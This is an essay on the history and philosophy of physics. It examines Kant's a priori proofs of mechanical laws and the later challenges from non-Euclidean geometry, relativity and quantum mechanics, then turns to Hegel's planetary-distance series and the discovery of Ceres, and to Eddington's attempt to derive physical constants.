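Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who taught philosophy at Königsberg in Prussia, tried to prove some of the same laws as Descartes without appealing to God. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued from the conditions that make experience possible. He thought we could know some laws of nature before making any observations, because we could never experience anything that violated these conditions.

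In *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786), Kant applied this idea to physics. He tried to prove that the quantity of matter never changes, that bodies have inertia, and that action and reaction are equal. Later physics contradicted several of the principles he relied on, and philosophers still disagree about how much of his idea survives.

### Geometry and causes

Kant thought that we can know geometry and the principle that every event has a cause without observation, even though neither follows from the meanings of words alone. He called such knowledge synthetic a priori.

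Jonathan Bennett, who prepared an English version of Kant's book, gives the example that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. According to Kant, we see that this is true by constructing a triangle in imagination, and analysing the concept of a triangle doesn't establish it. Measuring triangular objects would show only that it holds, roughly, for those objects.

Kant thought that an imagined triangle can tell us about real ones because space is the form in which our senses present things outside us, and does not exist independently of us. Whatever we perceive appears in that space and so obeys its geometry, although we know nothing of what things are like in themselves.

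Hume argued that reason alone cannot connect a cause with its effect. When one billiard ball rolls towards another, we can imagine a hundred different outcomes without contradiction. Kant held much the same view in 1766, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008) shows, but by 1781 he thought he had an answer.

Kant's answer starts from the order of our perceptions. Someone looking over a house may see the roof and then the door, and someone watching a ship drift downstream sees it higher up the river and then lower down. Both have one perception after another, but only the second person is watching something happen. The roof and the door exist together, and the viewer could have started with the door. Kant argued that we can't tell the two cases apart by checking our perceptions against time itself, because nobody perceives it. We have to suppose that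 the ship's later position follows from the earlier state of things by a rule. So anyone who experiences an event already assumes that it has a cause.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966) that this argument confuses two kinds of necessity. If someone watched the ship move downstream, that person's perceptions had to follow the order of its positions, but it does not follow that the ship had to move downstream. Kant's defenders reply that he was asking how the viewer can judge from perceptions alone that the ship moved at all. That describes his question fairly, but they still need an argument that a strict rule is the only possible answer.

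Scholars also disagree about what Kant meant to prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kant and Hume on Causality*, Lewis White Beck separated the principle that every event has some cause from the principle that the same cause always has the same effect, and thought Kant was defending only the first. *Kant on the Necessity of Causal Relations* calls these the weak and strong causal principles, and reports that interpreters remain divided over which of them Kant accepted. Physics needs the strong principle, because nobody could discover a law in a world where every event had a cause but no cause ever had the same effect twice.

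On either reading, Kant did not think reason could supply particular causal laws. If a stone gets warm, we know a priori that something caused the warming, but we need observation to learn that it was the sun.

### Starting from matter

The principles of the *Critique* apply to any world that people could experience, so they contain nothing specific about bodies. To get to physics, Kant added the concept of matter. He acknowledged that this concept was empirical, and he tried to take nothing else from experience. He considers matter in a different way in each of the book's four parts.

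| Part | Matter considered as | What Kant tried to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Phoronomy | a moving point | how two motions combine into one |
| Dynamics | something that fills space | that matter needs both repulsion and attraction |
| Mechanics | something that sets other matter moving | conservation of matter, inertia, equality of action and reaction |
| Phenomenology | something whose motion we can experience | which motions are merely possible, which actual and which necessary |

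Kant declared his empirical starting point, so it is not a hidden input, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Philosophy of Science* sets out a difficulty with it. If "matter" means anything that our outer senses can perceive, the concept hardly seems empirical. If it means something extended, movable and impenetrable, we can't know in advance that everything we detect will be like that. Neutrinos, for example, which physicists first detected in 1956, mostly pass straight through the Earth.

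Kant also held that a study of nature is a science only as far as it uses mathematics and has an a priori part. He called chemistry a systematic art instead of a science because its laws came from experience alone.

### The three laws of mechanics

To prove that the quantity of matter never changes, Kant started from the *Critique*'s principle that substances never begin or cease to exist. Matter consists of parts outside one another, and he argued that each movable part is itself a substance. The quantity of matter is the number of these parts, so it could change only if substances appeared or vanished. He contrasted matter, which can only be divided into pieces that still exist, with consciousness, which has no parts side by side and could fade gradually to nothing.

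Kant's argument for inertia uses the principle that every change has a cause. The only inner causes of change we know of are thoughts and desires, and matter has neither. Any change in a body's motion must therefore have a cause outside the body.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is not Newton's law of inertia. The argument also needs the premise that motion in a straight line at constant speed is not a change. A follower of Aristotle would reject that premise, and Descartes' argument from God's constancy had the same gap. Kant might have answered that we can always describe a moving body as at rest in a space that moves the other way, so steady motion is no different from rest. But we can describe a spinning or accelerating body this way too, even though passengers in a braking carriage can feel the difference between braking and rest. Experience of this kind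 shows that steady motion in a straight line is special.

The argument for equal action and reaction is more ingenious. When one body approaches another, the second also approaches the first by the same amount. Kant concluded there is no reason to assign more motion to one than the other. He measured motion by mass times speed, and so divided the speed of approach between the two bodies in inverse proportion to their masses.

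Suppose a body of mass 1 moves across a room at speed 3 and hits a resting body of mass 2. Kant gives the small body a speed of 2, and gives the large body, together with the room, a speed of 1 in the opposite direction. Each body then has 2 units of motion. If they do not rebound, the two motions cancel and both bodies stop. The room is still moving at speed 1, so people in it see the two bodies move off together at speed 1 in the small body's original direction. This is correct for lumps of wet clay. Kant also concluded, as Huygens had with his boat, that any body, however large, moves when any other hits it.

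The result depends on measuring motion by mass times speed. If Kant had used Leibniz's mass times speed squared, he would have given the small body a speed of about 1.76 and the large one about 1.24, and predicted that people in the room would see the bodies move off at 1.24. The claim that there is no reason to assign more motion to one body than to the other fits both measures. Kant did argue that a total amount of motion is a sum of many equal motions, which supports mass times speed as a definition but doesn't show that this quantity balances in collisions. Experiments with colliding pendulums had shown that more than a century earlier. Kant remarked that Newton had not ventured to prove the law a priori and had appealed to experience. Newton's caution seems justified, because Kant's proof works only with a measure of motion that had already been chosen on the basis of experience.

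### Attraction and repulsion

In the part on dynamics, Kant argued that matter fills space by a repelling force of a certain strength, so enough pressure can squeeze a body into a smaller space, but never to nothing. The usual explanation was that matter is solid and nothing can enter a place it already occupies. Kant thought this only restated the fact to be explained.

If matter had only this repelling force, Kant continued, nothing would stop it from spreading out forever, and there would be no appreciable amount of it anywhere. So it also needs an attracting force. With attraction alone, all matter would shrink to a point. Matter can therefore fill a definite region only if both forces act in it.

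Kant also argued that the attraction acts directly across empty space, at any distance. He reasoned that bodies can touch only if matter already exists, and that matter exists only because of attraction, so attraction cannot depend on touching. Cartesians objected that a thing cannot act where it is not. Kant replied that everything that acts on another thing acts outside itself, because if it acted only where it is, it would act only on itself.

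Kant was partly right about solidity. Physicists too explain it by forces, along with the behaviour of electrons, and they agree that enough pressure can compress any material. But the attraction that holds a stone together is electrical, and the gravity between its parts is far too weak to do so. Kant's argument shows at most that something must balance the repulsion, not that the balancing force is gravity or that it reaches across the universe.

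Kant used geometry to explain how attraction weakens with distance. Suppose a force spreads evenly from a point, as light does, and none of it gets lost. At distance *r* it covers a sphere of area 4π*r*². At twice the distance, the same total covers four times the area, so each patch receives a quarter as much. Kant suggested that repulsion instead spreads through a volume and falls off as the cube of the distance. If the distance between two parts of matter halves, the attraction becomes four times as strong and the repulsion eight times, which limits how close they can get. He said this law of repulsion was not essential to his theory.

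The argument from spheres assumes that the total stays the same at every distance, which is not true of every force. The force between protons and neutrons acts in the same three-dimensional space as gravity, but outside the nucleus it weakens much faster than the inverse square. The argument also assumes that space has three dimensions. In his first book, published in the 1740s, Kant had reasoned in the opposite direction, suggesting that space has three dimensions because substances act on each other by an inverse-square law, and that God could have chosen a different law and so produced a different kind of space. Geometry connects the inverse-square law to the three dimensions of space, but one of the two has to be established independently.

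### How much of Newton Kant thought a priori

Kant's statements about the law of gravity are hard to reconcile. In the *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783), he wrote that the inverse-square law seems to lie in the nature of things and is usually presented as knowable a priori. He added that no other law of attraction would suit a system of worlds. Three years later, he warned against asserting any law of attractive or repulsive forces a priori, and said that even the laws of gravity must be inferred from experience.

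According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Kant and Hume on Causality*, Kant considered Newton's laws of motion a priori and the inverse-square law of gravity empirical. On this reading, the law of gravity is still necessary in a weaker sense because of how physicists derive it. They start with Kepler's laws, which describe the observed motions of the planets, and use inertia to work out how strongly each planet accelerates towards the Sun. They then use the equality of action and reaction, and the claim that all matter attracts, to extend the result to every body in the universe.

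In Michael Friedman's 1992 interpretation, summarised in *Kant's Philosophy of Science*, Kant treated more of Newton's physics as a priori. Kant believed that nobody could observe absolute space, so he chose the centre of mass of the solar system as the standpoint from which to measure true motions. To find that centre, astronomers need the masses of the Sun and planets, which they work out by assuming that these bodies attract one another. Friedman concluded that Kant had to treat universal gravitation as a priori, because without it nobody could determine which motions are true.

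The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that Eric Watkins and Marius Stan think Kant's mechanics owes a good deal to Leibniz and his successors. Kant's list of laws supports their view, since it includes conservation of matter, which is not one of Newton's three laws, and omits Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration. Guyer (2004), in *The principles of judgment and the foundations of science*, describes Kant's book as an account of the concepts into which physicists must fit their empirical results, not as a work of empirical physics.

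These readings overlap more than they seem to. On all of them, Kant claimed to know a priori that every piece of matter attracts every other at any distance, since he offered a proof of it, but none implies that he could have calculated the length of Saturn's year without astronomical observations. He claimed much less than Descartes had, which made his claims harder to refute.

### Geometries other than Euclid's

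Euclid's parallel postulate, in its usual modern form, is that through a point not on a given line there is exactly one line that never meets it. For two thousand years mathematicians tried to prove this from Euclid's other postulates. Carl Friedrich Gauss came to doubt that anyone could, and wrote privately in 1817 that geometry belongs with mechanics and not with arithmetic, which is purely a priori. Nikolai Lobachevsky in 1829 and János Bolyai in 1832 published a geometry in which many parallels to the line pass through the point. In this geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and the shortfall grows with the triangle's area.

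In 1854 Bernhard Riemann described a much larger family of spaces, whose curvature can vary from place to place. The surface of a globe is a two-dimensional example. A triangle with one corner at the North Pole and the other two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed that Lobachevsky's plane geometry is consistent if Euclid's is, by constructing a model of it within Euclidean geometry.

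This does not refute Kant, though many people thought it did. He had said that geometry is synthetic, so he expected its denial to be free of contradiction. He had conceded that the idea of two straight lines enclosing a space contains no contradiction, but he denied that anyone could construct such a figure in imagination. Hermann von Helmholtz disputed this in the 1870s. He described in detail what people in a non-Euclidean space would see and measure, and argued that we can imagine such experiences. If he was right, our experience does not have to be Euclidean, and we have to measure to find out whether it is.

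### The eclipse of 1919

Einstein used Riemann's geometry in his general theory of relativity to describe how matter curves space and time. The theory predicted that starlight grazing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). If light fell towards the Sun as a fast particle would under Newton's law, it would bend by half as much, 0.87 arcseconds. The other half comes from the curvature of space, so measuring the deflection also tested Euclid's geometry near the Sun.

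Astronomers can see stars close to the Sun only during a total eclipse. On 29 May 1919 Eddington, who later argued that the mind supplies the laws of physics, observed one with Edwin Cottingham on the island of Príncipe, off West Africa. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson observed it from Sobral in Brazil. Both teams photographed the stars around the Sun and compared their positions with those in photographs of the same stars taken at night.

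| Telescope | Deflection at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) |
|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch lens | 1.98 |
| Príncipe, astrographic lens | 1.61 |
| Sobral, astrographic lens | 0.93 |
| Einstein's prediction | 1.75 |
| Newtonian prediction | 0.87 |

The third result favoured Newton, but the astronomers gave it little weight because the star images were blurred. They thought the Sun's heat had distorted the mirror that fed light to the telescope. Critics later suspected Eddington of favouring Einstein. In 1979 staff at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the blurred plates with a modern machine and got about 1.55, much closer to Einstein's figure. Radio astronomers have since confirmed his prediction to better than one part in a thousand.

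Henri Poincaré argued in 1902 that physicists could keep Euclid's geometry whatever they measured, by supposing that some force bends light and changes the length of measuring rods. Physicists have since written versions of Einstein's theory in which gravity is a field on a flat background. This field affects every rod, clock and ray of light alike, so no measurement reveals the background. Physicists can therefore keep Euclid's geometry as a choice of description, but Kant had claimed that it was true of everything we can perceive.

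### Motion, matter and causes

Relativity also conflicts with the opening part of Kant's book, where he thought he had proved that two speeds in the same direction simply add. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905), speeds *u* and *v* combine to (*u* + *v*)/(1 + *uv*/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. If a ship travelling at half the speed of light launches a probe forwards at half the speed of light relative to the ship, the probe moves at four fifths of the speed of light, not the full speed. Hippolyte Fizeau had measured an effect of this kind in 1851, when he found that light in flowing water gains only about 44 per cent of the water's speed. At everyday speeds the difference is too small to notice, which may be why Kant's rule seemed to need no evidence.

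Kant also argued, wrongly, that attraction acts immediately at any distance. In 2017 detectors picked up gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars about 130 million light years away, and a flash of gamma rays arrived 1.7 seconds later. This confirmed very precisely that changes in gravity travel at the speed of light, as Einstein's theory predicts.

The conservation of matter failed in two ways. Einstein showed in 1905 that a body loses mass when it gives off energy. A helium nucleus, for example, has about 0.75 per cent less mass than two separate protons and two separate neutrons. In the 1930s physicists found that when an electron meets its antiparticle, the positron, both disappear and leave only radiation. Kant had ruled this out because he thought that a piece of matter could break up but never cease to exist.

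One could reply that energy is the real substance and that its quantity stays the same. This would save the principle of the *Critique* but not the law of mechanics. It would also make the principle much less useful, because it would then establish only that something persists, and physicists would have to find out what. Descartes' followers could have defended God's constancy in the same way.

Quantum mechanics challenges the principle that every event follows from an earlier state by a strict rule. Two identical radium atoms can decay centuries apart. The theory gives the probability that an atom will decay in any given period, but nothing in its description of the two explains why one decays first. Werner Heisenberg wrote in 1927 that quantum mechanics had established the failure of the law of causality.

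The evidence from radioactive decay does not prove that there are uncaused events. In some interpretations of quantum mechanics, such as David Bohm's, hidden facts determine each decay, and these interpretations predict the same observations as those in which nothing does. The philosopher Grete Hermann argued in 1935 that physicists can trace the causes of a quantum event after it has happened, even though they could not have predicted it. The evidence does count against Kant's argument that we cannot experience events at all unless we assume strict causes. Physicists record decays, put them in order and agree about them, and many of them do so while believing that nothing determines when each atom decays. A Kantian can answer that their clocks and counters still work by ordinary causes, but the instruments only need to be very reliable to record decays.

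### What Kant's successors kept

Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Relativity and A Priori Knowledge* (1920), argued that Kant had used "a priori" in two senses: necessarily true for all time, and *constitutive*, meaning needed to define a theory's objects. Reichenbach gave up necessity and kept the constitutive role. To test Newton's law of gravity, for instance, a physicist needs a way to tell which bodies are accelerating, which Euclid's geometry and the laws of motion provide. Reichenbach thought Kant had taken for granted that such principles could never conflict with experience, and that relativity had shown they could. Moritz Schlick objected in letters that principles people can replace are just conventions, and Reichenbach soon stopped calling them a priori.

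Ernst Cassirer tried to save more of Kant in 1921. He argued that the a priori part is the demand that experience form a lawful whole, together with whatever very general features remain as one theory replaces another. Euclid's geometry, in his view, had never been essential. He later held that quantum mechanics also meets the demand for lawfulness, because its probabilities follow exact laws. His version is hard to refute, but a physicist can learn very little from it for the same reason, since Newton's physics, Einstein's physics and the inverse-cube world are all lawful wholes.

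Friedman revived Reichenbach's idea in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001), calling it the *relativised a priori*. On his account, each major theory has its own constitutive principles, which scientists must accept before they can test its empirical laws. In Newton's physics these principles include Euclid's geometry and the laws of motion. In general relativity they include Riemann's mathematics and the principle that free fall is locally indistinguishable from the absence of gravity. Constitutive principles change in scientific revolutions, and philosophical reflection helps scientists find new ones.

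Followers of W. V. Quine object that this is only a difference of degree. Quine held that experience tests our beliefs together, and that we are more reluctant to give up some of them, such as mathematics. Friedman answers that some parts of a theory must be in place before others can be tested. Newton's law of gravity would have no testable meaning without a definition of acceleration, while the definition makes sense without the law. This seems right about how theories work, and it explains why Kant found the laws of motion so different from ordinary discoveries.

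But it does not show that the laws of nature come from reason. Kant thought that we could know the framework of physics in advance because no other was possible for us. If several frameworks are possible, people need evidence to choose between them, so their choice depends at least indirectly on observation. Friedman can fairly point out that reasoning was important here, since Riemann described curved spaces sixty years before Einstein needed them. But Riemann himself said in 1854 that we could learn only from experience which of these geometries is true of physical space.

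## Planetary distances from number series: Hegel's dissertation and the discovery of Ceres

Some thinkers hoped to find the planets' distances from the Sun in a series of numbers. The best-known attempt is the Titius-Bode rule, which two German scholars published in 1766 and 1772. In 1801 the philosopher Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel offered a different series in a dissertation for the University of Jena. His series had no place for a planet between Mars and Jupiter, where the Titius-Bode rule had one and where an astronomer had found Ceres earlier that year. Writers have ridiculed Hegel for this ever since.

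The gap between Mars and Jupiter had already puzzled Kepler. As Hoskin recounts in *Bode's Law and the Discovery of Ceres*, in 1596 Kepler tried adding an invisible planet there, but the gap was still too wide. He then fitted the five regular solids, such as the cube, between the spheres of the six known planets. Since there are only five such solids, this seemed to explain why there were exactly six planets. The discovery of Uranus in 1781 showed that there were more than six.

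### The Titius-Bode rule

If the Earth's distance from the Sun is 1, the rule places the planets at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, where *n* is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and 2 for Mars. This gives 0.7, 1.0 and 1.6. The next value, 2.8, matched no known planet, but the two after it are 5.2 for Jupiter and 10.0 for Saturn.

Mercury needs special treatment because the rule gives its distance, 0.4, only if the second term vanishes. *Bode's Law and the Missing Planet*, a note in *Nature* on the rule's bicentenary, points out that *n* must then be minus infinity. Setting *n* to −1, −2 and so on gives 0.55, 0.475 and infinitely many other distances between Mercury and Venus, where there are no planets.

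Johann Daniel Titius, a professor at Wittenberg, added the rule to his translation of a book by the naturalist Charles Bonnet without marking it as an addition. Hoskin finds very similar numbers in David Gregory's astronomy textbook of 1702, which put the planets at 4, 7, 10, 15, 52 and 95. Titius had 16 rather than 15 for Mars and 100 rather than 95 for Saturn. He said he was dividing Saturn's distance into 100 parts, but he rounded the distances towards the pattern. On that scale Venus should be at 7.6, the Earth at 10.5 and Jupiter at 54.5, where he had 7, 10 and 52.

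Titius proposed that undiscovered moons of Mars filled the gap. The astronomer Johann Elert Bode, who copied the rule into his own book, proposed a planet instead. Both argued that God would not have left so large a space empty. But Newton, who also believed that God had arranged the planets, thought God had left the gap deliberately, to keep the gravity of Jupiter and Saturn from disturbing the smaller planets.

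It is not very hard to find a series that fits six numbers, as the Linda Hall Library says in an essay on Bode. Uranus was better evidence for the rule, because Titius and Bode had published the rule years before William Herschel discovered the planet and so could not have adjusted it to fit. The rule gives a distance of 19.6 for the planet after Saturn. Anders Johan Lexell calculated 18.93 after the discovery, and the modern value is about 19.2.

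### Hegel's dissertation

Hegel needed the dissertation to qualify as a lecturer. David Healan's English version, *Planet Orbits* (2006), shows that most of it is an attack on Newton, whom Hegel accused of mistaking the lines in geometrical diagrams for physical forces. The number series comes only at the end.

Before that, Hegel claimed to derive Kepler's law relating the planets' periods to their distances. He treated a planet's distance as a line and its motion as a square, and combined them into a cube. He said this cube is the same for all planets because gravity is one and constant. The argument is obscure, but if the line is the distance *r* and the square is the speed squared, *v*², then the cube is *rv*². Under inverse-square gravity, *rv*² is also the same for every planet, which leads to Kepler's law.

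However, a line and a square can also combine as *r*²*v*. If *r*²*v* were the same for every planet, the period would grow as the cube of the distance, and Saturn would take about 870 years to orbit the Sun, as in the corrected version of Newton's spherical vortex. Hegel squared the motion on the grounds that motion unites time and space, but it is hard to see how anyone could have chosen *rv*² for that reason without already knowing Kepler's law.

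Hegel was plainly wrong about pendulums. He argued that the slowing of Richer's pendulum near the equator could just as well mean that gravity is stronger there and holds the bob more firmly to the vertical, but stronger gravity makes a pendulum swing faster.

### The series from the *Timaeus*

In Plato's dialogue *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman builds the world using the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 8 and 27, all powers of two or three. Hegel replaced 8 with 16, which gave him 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 16 and 27, one number for each known planet. He then raised each number after the first to the power 4/3. For the first he used the cube root of 3, about 1.4, because 1 raised to any power is still 1.

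Hegel's figures give only the ratios between the distances, so comparing them with measurements requires a scale factor. The table divides them by 3.955, the value that makes the largest percentage error as small as possible. The measured distances come from Chambers's *Bode's Law*, part of a nineteenth-century handbook of astronomy.

| Body | Number Hegel used | Hegel's figure | Hegel's figure, scaled | Titius-Bode rule | Measured distance |
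|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 1 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 2 | 2.56 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 3 | 4.37 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 4 | 6.34 | 1.60 | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres | none | none | none | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 9 | 18.75 | 4.74 | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 16 | 40.34 | 10.20 | 10.0 | 9.54 |
| Uranus | 27 | 81 | 20.48 | 19.6 | 19.18 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | none | none | none | 38.8 | 30.04 |

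Neuser, who published a German translation of the dissertation with a commentary in 1986, put Hegel's largest error at 8.3 per cent. But no single scale brings the largest error below about 10.5 per cent, because Hegel's figures place the Earth 1.71 times as far from the Sun as Venus at any scale, and the true ratio is 1.38. For the same seven planets, the largest error in the Titius-Bode rule is about 5 per cent.

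Even this rough fit depends on Hegel's adjustments. If he had kept Plato's 8, the scaled distances after Mars would have been 4.0, 4.7 and 20.5, with two planets close to Jupiter's place and none near Saturn's. The first six numbers in Plato's series add up to the seventh, 27, but replacing 8 with 16 raises their sum to 35. If Hegel had kept 1 as the first term, Mercury would have been about a third too close to the Sun. He gave no reason for using the power 4/3, and he made small arithmetic mistakes, such as calculating 2 to that power as 2.56 instead of 2.52.

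Hegel changed the formula for Saturn's moons. He made the distances of the first four proportional to the cube roots of 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is correct to within about 2 per cent. For the outer three he had to skip some powers of two and, as Neuser reconstructs the garbled formula, use values halfway between others. Hegel also noted that the periods of the first four are proportional to the square roots of the same numbers, but this follows from the distances by Kepler's law, so it isn't independent support for the formula. These changes are clear cases of hidden empirical input, because they fitted the formula to distances that were already known.

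### The discovery of Ceres

Foderà Serio, Manara and Sicoli, in *Giuseppe Piazzi and the Discovery of Ceres*, use letters from the time to date the discovery. Giuseppe Piazzi was measuring star positions in Palermo on 1 January 1801 when he recorded a faint star in Taurus. By 4 January he was sure it was moving, and he announced it as a comet. Later that month he told a friend privately that it might be "something better than a comet". He last observed it on 11 February, after following it for only about 2.5 per cent of its orbit.

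Piazzi's letter reached Bode on 20 March. Bode checked that the observations fitted a circular orbit at the missing planet's distance, and quickly announced that the planet had been found. By the end of June most astronomers agreed. But they could not find Ceres again in August, and some began to doubt that it existed. That autumn the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, then 24, worked out a much better orbit from Piazzi's few observations. Franz Xaver von Zach used Gauss's orbit to search for Ceres. He observed it on 7 December without recognising it, and confirmed the recovery on 31 December.

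Hegel defended twelve theses on 27 August 1801, his 31st birthday. Martin Walter, who edited the Latin text as *Dissertatio philosophica de orbitis planetarum* (2022), reports that Hegel did not hand in the dissertation itself until 18 October. Hegel therefore finished it while Ceres was lost. A Jena newspaper had reported the discovery that spring, but in the dissertation he wrote only that astronomers were eagerly looking for a planet in the gap. He may have missed the news or doubted it.

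The Titius-Bode rule contributed less to the discovery of Ceres than people often suppose. In September 1800 Zach and his colleagues planned a search by 24 astronomers, including Piazzi, but they had not yet invited him when he found Ceres while making a star catalogue. Gauss's method for calculating its orbit did not assume the distance given by the rule. The rule's main effect was to persuade Bode and others that Piazzi's object was a planet. Zach was so impressed with the rule that he claimed, according to Neuser, that no other science had made as many discoveries a priori as astronomy.

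### What Hegel claimed about the gap

In the popular version, Hegel proved by pure reason that there could be no planet between Mars and Jupiter. The botanist Matthias Schleiden accused him of the "dialectical annihilation" of Ceres. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Broca's Brain* that Hegel had declared in 1799 or 1800 that the solar system could contain no new objects. When someone told Hegel that the facts were against him, he supposedly replied, "So much the worse for the facts." Walter thinks this remark was first attributed to him in 1866, 35 years after his death, in the preface to a French translation of Darwin.

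Hegel's claim was conditional. If Plato's series gives the true order of nature, he wrote, there is a great space between the fourth and fifth planets, and no planet is missing there. Bertrand Beaumont defended him against the legend in *Mind* in 1954, as did Edward Craig and Michael Hoskin in 1992. Neuser agrees that Hegel left open whether the series was right. Walter adds that doubting that the gap held a major planet did not mean denying that any object was there, and that serious astronomers were still debating what Piazzi had seen.

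Hegel did favor one of the two series, however. He called the astronomers' rule an arithmetic progression and said it was of no interest to philosophy because it did not proceed by powers. This was a strange objection, since the rule multiplies powers of two by 0.3 and adds 0.4 to each result.

Some of Hegel's defenders think the series was a joke. William Ashworth, in the Linda Hall Library's *Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel* (2019), argues that Hegel was showing how little an arbitrary series can predict by producing another that fitted the planets without a gap. Ashworth also misdates the dissertation to a few months before Piazzi's discovery; it came several months after. Neuser considers a similar reading. Astronomers had published many such series in the 1790s, and just before giving his own, Hegel described how people who find something like a law try to make awkward facts fit it. He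 also made fun of Newton's apple, comparing it to the apples that caused the fall of man and the fall of Troy.

There is better evidence that Hegel was at least partly serious. At the start of the dissertation, he promised to use a famous ancient example to show philosophy's real strength in determining quantities. He also applied number series to the moons of Jupiter and Saturn, which would hardly have been necessary in a parody. Neuser himself notes that Hegel preferred series of powers all his life. In the first edition of his *Encyclopaedia* (1817), Hegel wrote that he was no longer satisfied with what he had said about the planets' distances, which he probably would not have done if it had been a joke. He later said in lectures that nobody had yet found a law for the distances, but that the question was necessary.

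Paul Redding, in *Plato, Kepler, and Newton as Cosmologists*, also takes the reference to Plato seriously, but as a lesson in the logic that empirical science needs, not as a theory of the planets. This may explain why Hegel turned to the *Timaeus*, but not why he changed 8 to 16. It also fits the wider aim that Follesa (2022) describes in *Cosmology, Astronomy, and Philosophy around 1800* of deducing a priori a unified view of nature that experiments alone could not supply. Most likely, Hegel thought reason must lie behind the distances and offered Plato's series only as a possibility.

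### Neptune and other planetary systems

Hegel's conditional conclusion turned out to be true in the sense that no major planet is missing from the gap between Mars and Jupiter, but his series gives no good reason to believe this. In 1802 Herschel argued that Ceres was too small to count as a planet and proposed the word "asteroid". Ceres is about 940 kilometres across, and all the asteroids together have only a few per cent of the Moon's mass.

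The Titius-Bode rule had no better foundation, since nobody had explained why the distances should double in this way. But it made riskier predictions, and the next one failed. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams both started from distances close to the rule's when they calculated the position of the planet disturbing Uranus. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to the direction Le Verrier had given, but its distance from the Sun is 30.0 astronomical units and the rule gives 38.8, an error of 29 per cent.

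The rule's earlier successes may simply reflect the spacing that planets need for stable orbits. In 1998 Wayne Hayes and Scott Tremaine generated random planetary systems by computer and rejected those in which neighbouring planets were too close together to have stable orbits. The remaining systems generally fitted a rule of this type about as well as the solar system does. When they allowed one gap and let the rule ignore up to three planets, the solar system fitted better than the random ones. But they thought this comparison unfair, because astronomers had chosen those exceptions to suit the solar system.

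Planets around other stars, which Titius and Bode didn't know about, provide another test. In 2013 Timothy Bovaird and Charles Lineweaver used a more general rule, in which each planet's period is a fixed multiple of the one before. Most of the systems they examined fitted it better than our own does, especially when they allowed for undiscovered planets. They then predicted 141 more planets in 68 systems. The following year Chelsea Huang and Gáspár Bakos searched data from the Kepler space telescope for 97 of these and found only five candidates near the predicted periods. Some of the others may be too small to detect or never pass in front of their stars as seen from Earth. Even allowing for this, Huang and Bakos concluded that the rule's ability to predict planets was questionable.

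## Constants from the structure of measurement: Eddington's fundamental theory

Arthur Eddington, who had photographed the eclipse of 1919 from Príncipe, was one of the leading astronomers of his time. From 1929 until his death in 1944, he tried to derive the laws and constants of physics from the way people make measurements. Like Kant, he thought the mind supplies the form of physical law. Kant had left the numbers to observation, but Eddington claimed to calculate the strength of electromagnetism, the masses of the proton and electron, and the number of particles in the universe.

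Eddington set out the theory in *Relativity Theory of Protons and Electrons* (1936) and in *Fundamental Theory*, which Whittaker edited after Eddington's death. Many of its results agreed closely with the measurements of the day, one of which was badly wrong.

### The fishing net

In *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, based on lectures he gave in 1938, Eddington imagined a scientist who studies sea life with a net. The scientist concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. Anyone could have predicted the rule about length by measuring the mesh, without looking at any fish. The rule about gills is less secure, because the next catch might contradict it.

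The net stands for the senses and habits of thought people use to observe, and the catch stands for physics. Eddington called this view *selective subjectivism*. Physicists accept only what their ways of observing can catch, so some of their laws describe the net rather than the sea. Such laws have no exceptions, and people can discover them by studying how they observe. *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything* (Kragh, 2015) shows that in 1920 Eddington credited the mind with the laws of mechanics and gravitation, and thought that laws which fitted no rational scheme came from the world itself. By 1938 he believed that all the fundamental laws came from the mind.

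Eddington's best example was the theory of relativity. If no conceivable experiment can measure a quantity, he argued, no law can depend on it. No experiment can determine how fast the Earth moves through the ether, the medium once thought to carry light. He thought special relativity followed from requiring that no law depend on such quantities.

This is a reasonable account of relativity, but physicists learned from experiments that they could not detect motion through the ether, most famously from Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's in 1887. In a universe with a detectable ether, people with the same senses and habits of thought could have measured their speed through it, so the limit on what people can observe is partly a fact about the world.

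It is also hard to see how the net could determine a constant. The mesh sets a minimum length for the fish it catches but doesn't determine their average length. In a 1940 review, *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science*, the philosopher C. D. Broad objected that an argument can reach a particular number only if a premise contains a particular number. He suggested that Eddington might use the number 4, since people perceive three dimensions of space and also need a date to locate an event.

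### An intelligence that has never seen our universe

At the end of his 1936 book, Eddington described an intelligence that knows nothing of our universe but understands the system of thought by which people interpret their experience. He adapted it from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who had imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future from the present state of every particle. Eddington thought his version could work out all the physics that people have learned by experiment, including the existence and properties of radium, but could not work out the size of the Earth.

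Eddington distinguished general laws from particular facts. Any nucleus with 88 protons belongs to radium, so a reasoner who knew the laws of matter could work out how radium behaves without seeing any. The size of the Earth is a particular fact, because it depends on how much dust and rock happened to gather in one place. Eddington grouped the number of particles in the universe with the general laws. A 1947 review in *The Spectator* summarised his claim as the idea that a perfect reasoner who knew physicists' methods could deduce the fundamental laws without observations.

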